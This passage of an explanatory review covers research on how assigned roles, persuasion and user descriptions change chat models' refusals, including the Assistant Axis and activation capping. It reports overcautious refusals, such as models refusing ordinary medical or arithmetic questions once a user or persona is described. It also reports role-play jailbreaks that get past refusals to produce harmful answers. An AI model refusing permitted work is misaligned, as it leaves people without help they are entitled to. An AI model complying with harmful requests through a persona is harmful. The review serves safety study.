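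Shanahan and colleagues also reject the idea that a jailbreak reveals what a model really thinks. They argue that the training text contains characters of every sort, good and bad, and that the model has no true voice behind them. However, they mainly discuss models that have only been pretrained. They acknowledge that it is unclear how later training affects their account, and every chat model has had such training.

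Anthropic extends the account to chat models, but one of its own observations suggests that refusal is not only a habit of the Assistant character. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon. The document contained no user and no Assistant, yet Claude always changed the subject. Anthropic discusses one view that post-training can add something like a content filter that applies to everything the model writes. If so, a role might remove the Assistant's disclaimers about having no personality without affecting the model's refusals of the most dangerous requests.

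### Activations, directions and interventions

A chat model converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Researchers call these numbers activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to a concept, but a pattern across many of them can. A direction is such a pattern, written as a list of weights *v* with one weight for each activation in the list *h*. The following score measures how strongly the pattern is present:

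*score* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + *h*₃*v*₃ + …

The score along a direction is a weighted sum of the model's activations. With two activations, 3 and 1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. To find a direction, researchers often average the activations over many texts with some property and subtract the average over similar texts without it. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns that control character traits, and the company loosely compares them to parts of the brain.

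A score that rises whenever a model refuses shows only a correlation, because the direction may track the topic of the request without influencing the reply. An intervention tests this by changing the activations but not the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that models started refusing harmless instructions when researchers added a "refusal direction" to their activations. The instructions had not changed, so the change in activations must have caused the refusals.

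This kind of result shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it does so when a user assigns a role. To test that, researchers must assign the role, block the change it makes to the activations, and see whether the behaviour returns to normal. They must also check the model's other abilities, because a crude intervention can stop a harmful answer by making the model incoherent.

### The Assistant Axis

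Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran this kind of test on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models that newer ones have since surpassed. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies per role, and gave another 1,200 replies as its normal self. A second model judged whether each reply expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

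They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the patterns that best separated the averages. The strongest pattern was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between them. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covered all the roles, the normal Assistant was 0.03 from the end with the reviewers. On the next nine patterns it was much nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues used this finding to define a direction:

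*Assistant Axis* = average activations as the Assistant − average activations over all fully played roles

The less a role resembles the Assistant, the further it moves a model along the axis, so a ghost moves it much further than a consultant does. When the researchers assigned roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to claim another identity. After this push, Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A light role is hard to place on the axis because it tells the model to be human but doesn't specify a personality.

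The axis exists before post-training. When the researchers pushed two pretrained models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits the theory that developers build the Assistant out of characters the model has already learned.

### Limiting the movement

To see how this movement affects safety, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a role likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. The researchers then stopped the models from moving too far from the Assistant by setting a minimum score, *τ*, on the axis:

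*new activations* = *h* − *v* × min(*score* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *τ* is 5 and *v* has a length of one. The formula then leaves a score of 7 unchanged but raises a score of 2 to 5 by adding three units of the Assistant direction. Lu and colleagues applied this limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set *τ* to roughly the score of an average Assistant reply.

The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because the prompts still contained the roles, the drop in harmful answers is good evidence that movement away from the Assistant causes many of them. Other causes must remain, though, because a 60% reduction would bring a rate of 65.3% down to about 26%, and one of 88.5% down to about 35%, both far above the rates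 without a role. The reduction might also be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers chose the best of many settings based on these same tests.

The models could become safer while keeping their roles. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading. With the limit in place, it still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations towards the Assistant. Harmful answers fell considerably, but refusals rose only slightly because the models usually gave a harmless answer instead.

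Distance from the Assistant also poorly predicts what a particular character will do. In another test, the models answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies close to the Assistant rarely led to harmful ones. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

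### Why a role may wear off

A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Practical tasks kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands to describe inner experience moved them away. A questionnaire about feelings might therefore move a model away from the Assistant even without a preamble.

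In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen's activations moved in the other direction. Without the limit, Qwen gave unethical information at first, but after several ordinary requests for explanations its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Something similar may have happened to GPT-3.5 when, after 488 questionnaire items, it refused to keep pretending to be human, but nobody measured its activations.

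Newer models can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured the behaviour of 23 models from ten organisations during long coding sessions. It found drift in models from more than one developer, both in those that reason before answering and in those that don't. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. These results differ somewhat from those of Lu and colleagues, whose three models stayed within the Assistant's range throughout coding conversations of up to 15 turns. The difference may be due to the longer sessions in *ContextEcho*, or to its measuring drift from what the models wrote rather than from their activations.

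### What a role leaves in place

A model can move away from the Assistant without losing all of its traits. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study Gemma 3 4B, a small model that is no longer current. This tool breaks activations down into many features. Only a few are active at once, and many match a recognisable concept. The researchers compared the normal Assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories the model wrote about other characters.

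Features linked to the Assistant's habits, such as offering help and reassurance, were active in an average of 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the roles' samples, but in almost none of the stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every role, including the dog. The roles also activated features linked to immersive writing. One of these was active in at least 90.8% of the samples for each role, compared with 7.7% of the Assistant's samples.

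Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model given a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds a character to it, and they found support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. This would explain why a model can play a part and still break off to say that it is an AI. But the user messages in the study were all emotional, which probably brought out the Assistant's comforting habits more than a questionnaire would. The four roles were also harmless, so the study can't show how much of the Assistant remains in a character who claims to have no rules.

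The core that remains when a model is given a role doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse requests. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that persona, refusal and the Assistant Axis are distinct directions in two small, dated models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that the persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal.

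### The model's picture of its user

Prompts often describe the user as well as the model. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that a model's willingness to answer harmful requests depended on what sort of person it took the user to be. They mainly studied Llama 2 13B, which is long obsolete. When interventions gave the model a more favourable picture of the user, it answered more of the requests and interpreted them more charitably. In one case, it took a request for misinformation as an exercise in critical thinking.

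When users described themselves favourably, only claiming to be curious made the model significantly more likely to answer. Self-descriptions in general tended to increase refusals, even of harmless requests. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model was sceptical of people who vouched for themselves.

A description of the user can also stop a model from answering an ordinary factual question. A later study with the same title, *Who's Asking?* (2025), tested models including Claude 3.5 Haiku, since superseded, with and without such descriptions. In 868 cases, a model responded that it did not know the answer to a question it had answered without a description. In one example, a retired person asked about Parkinson's disease. The model treated this as a request for medical advice and refused, although it had answered correctly without the description.

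### Comparing the explanations

These findings suggest three ways in which a preamble could change how likely a model is to answer. The role could at least partly displace the Assistant. The preamble could change the purpose the model infers for the request. Or the model could identify the preamble itself as suspect. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main results.

| Result | Assistant displaced | Purpose judged differently | Preamble recognised as suspect |
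|---|---|---|---|
| A light role raised response rates on questionnaires | Yes | Possibly | No |
| GPT-3.5 declined calculations as a disabled person | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems given a lower status followed more harmful requests | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Keeping models near the Assistant reduced harmful answers | Yes | No | No |
| Persuasive wording raised compliance | No | Yes | No |
| A description of the user led to a refusal | No | Yes | Possibly |
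| A rule-breaking character lowered GLM-4-Plus's response rate | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Refusal rates differed between near-synonyms for one identity | No | Possibly | Possibly |

Displacement explains the widest range of results. It is also the only explanation researchers have tested by blocking the change inside the model, although they used harmful requests, not questionnaires.

The idea that a role displaces the Assistant doesn't explain refusals in which the Assistant remains. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe replies in which a model declined the role of a gay person on the grounds that it was an AI and had no personal experiences. Since the model rejected the role, the role can't have displaced the Assistant. Displacement also doesn't explain why persuasion worked, because the persuasion added no role.

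Added details can make the purpose of a request seem better or worse, so a change in perceived purpose can explain both decreases and increases in refusals. It may also explain some refusals under assigned identities, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list some replies that reject the content as inappropriate and others that reject the persona. This explanation is less relevant to questionnaires, since an item about enjoying parties is harmless whoever asks it.

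This flexibility also makes the explanation hard to refute unless researchers measure the model's judgement separately from its reply. The studies that come closest to doing this suggest the explanation is incomplete. When asked directly, models identified most requests for help with scientific misconduct as improper, yet they carried out many of them. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally when a role leads them to comply. This suggests that the role need not make the request look innocent. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, also treats reading the user's intent charitably and adopting a persona as separate routes to compliance.

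GLM-4-Plus answered far fewer harmless questions under the rule-breaking character, and the most natural explanation is that it recognised the preamble as suspect. This can't explain why the same character raised response rates on the other five models, unless their developers had not trained them to recognise it. It also fits poorly with refusals under ordinary identities such as "black person", which is not a known jailbreak, though a model could have learned to react to particular words in a similar way.

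Measuring a model's activations could separate these causes. When the model begins to refuse, its activations should be near the Assistant end of the axis if it has recognised and rejected the preamble, and further away if it is refusing in character. Lu and colleagues left out replies that didn't express the assigned role, so their axis describes roles that the models accepted. The discarded replies would be a good place to look for refusals that a role causes.
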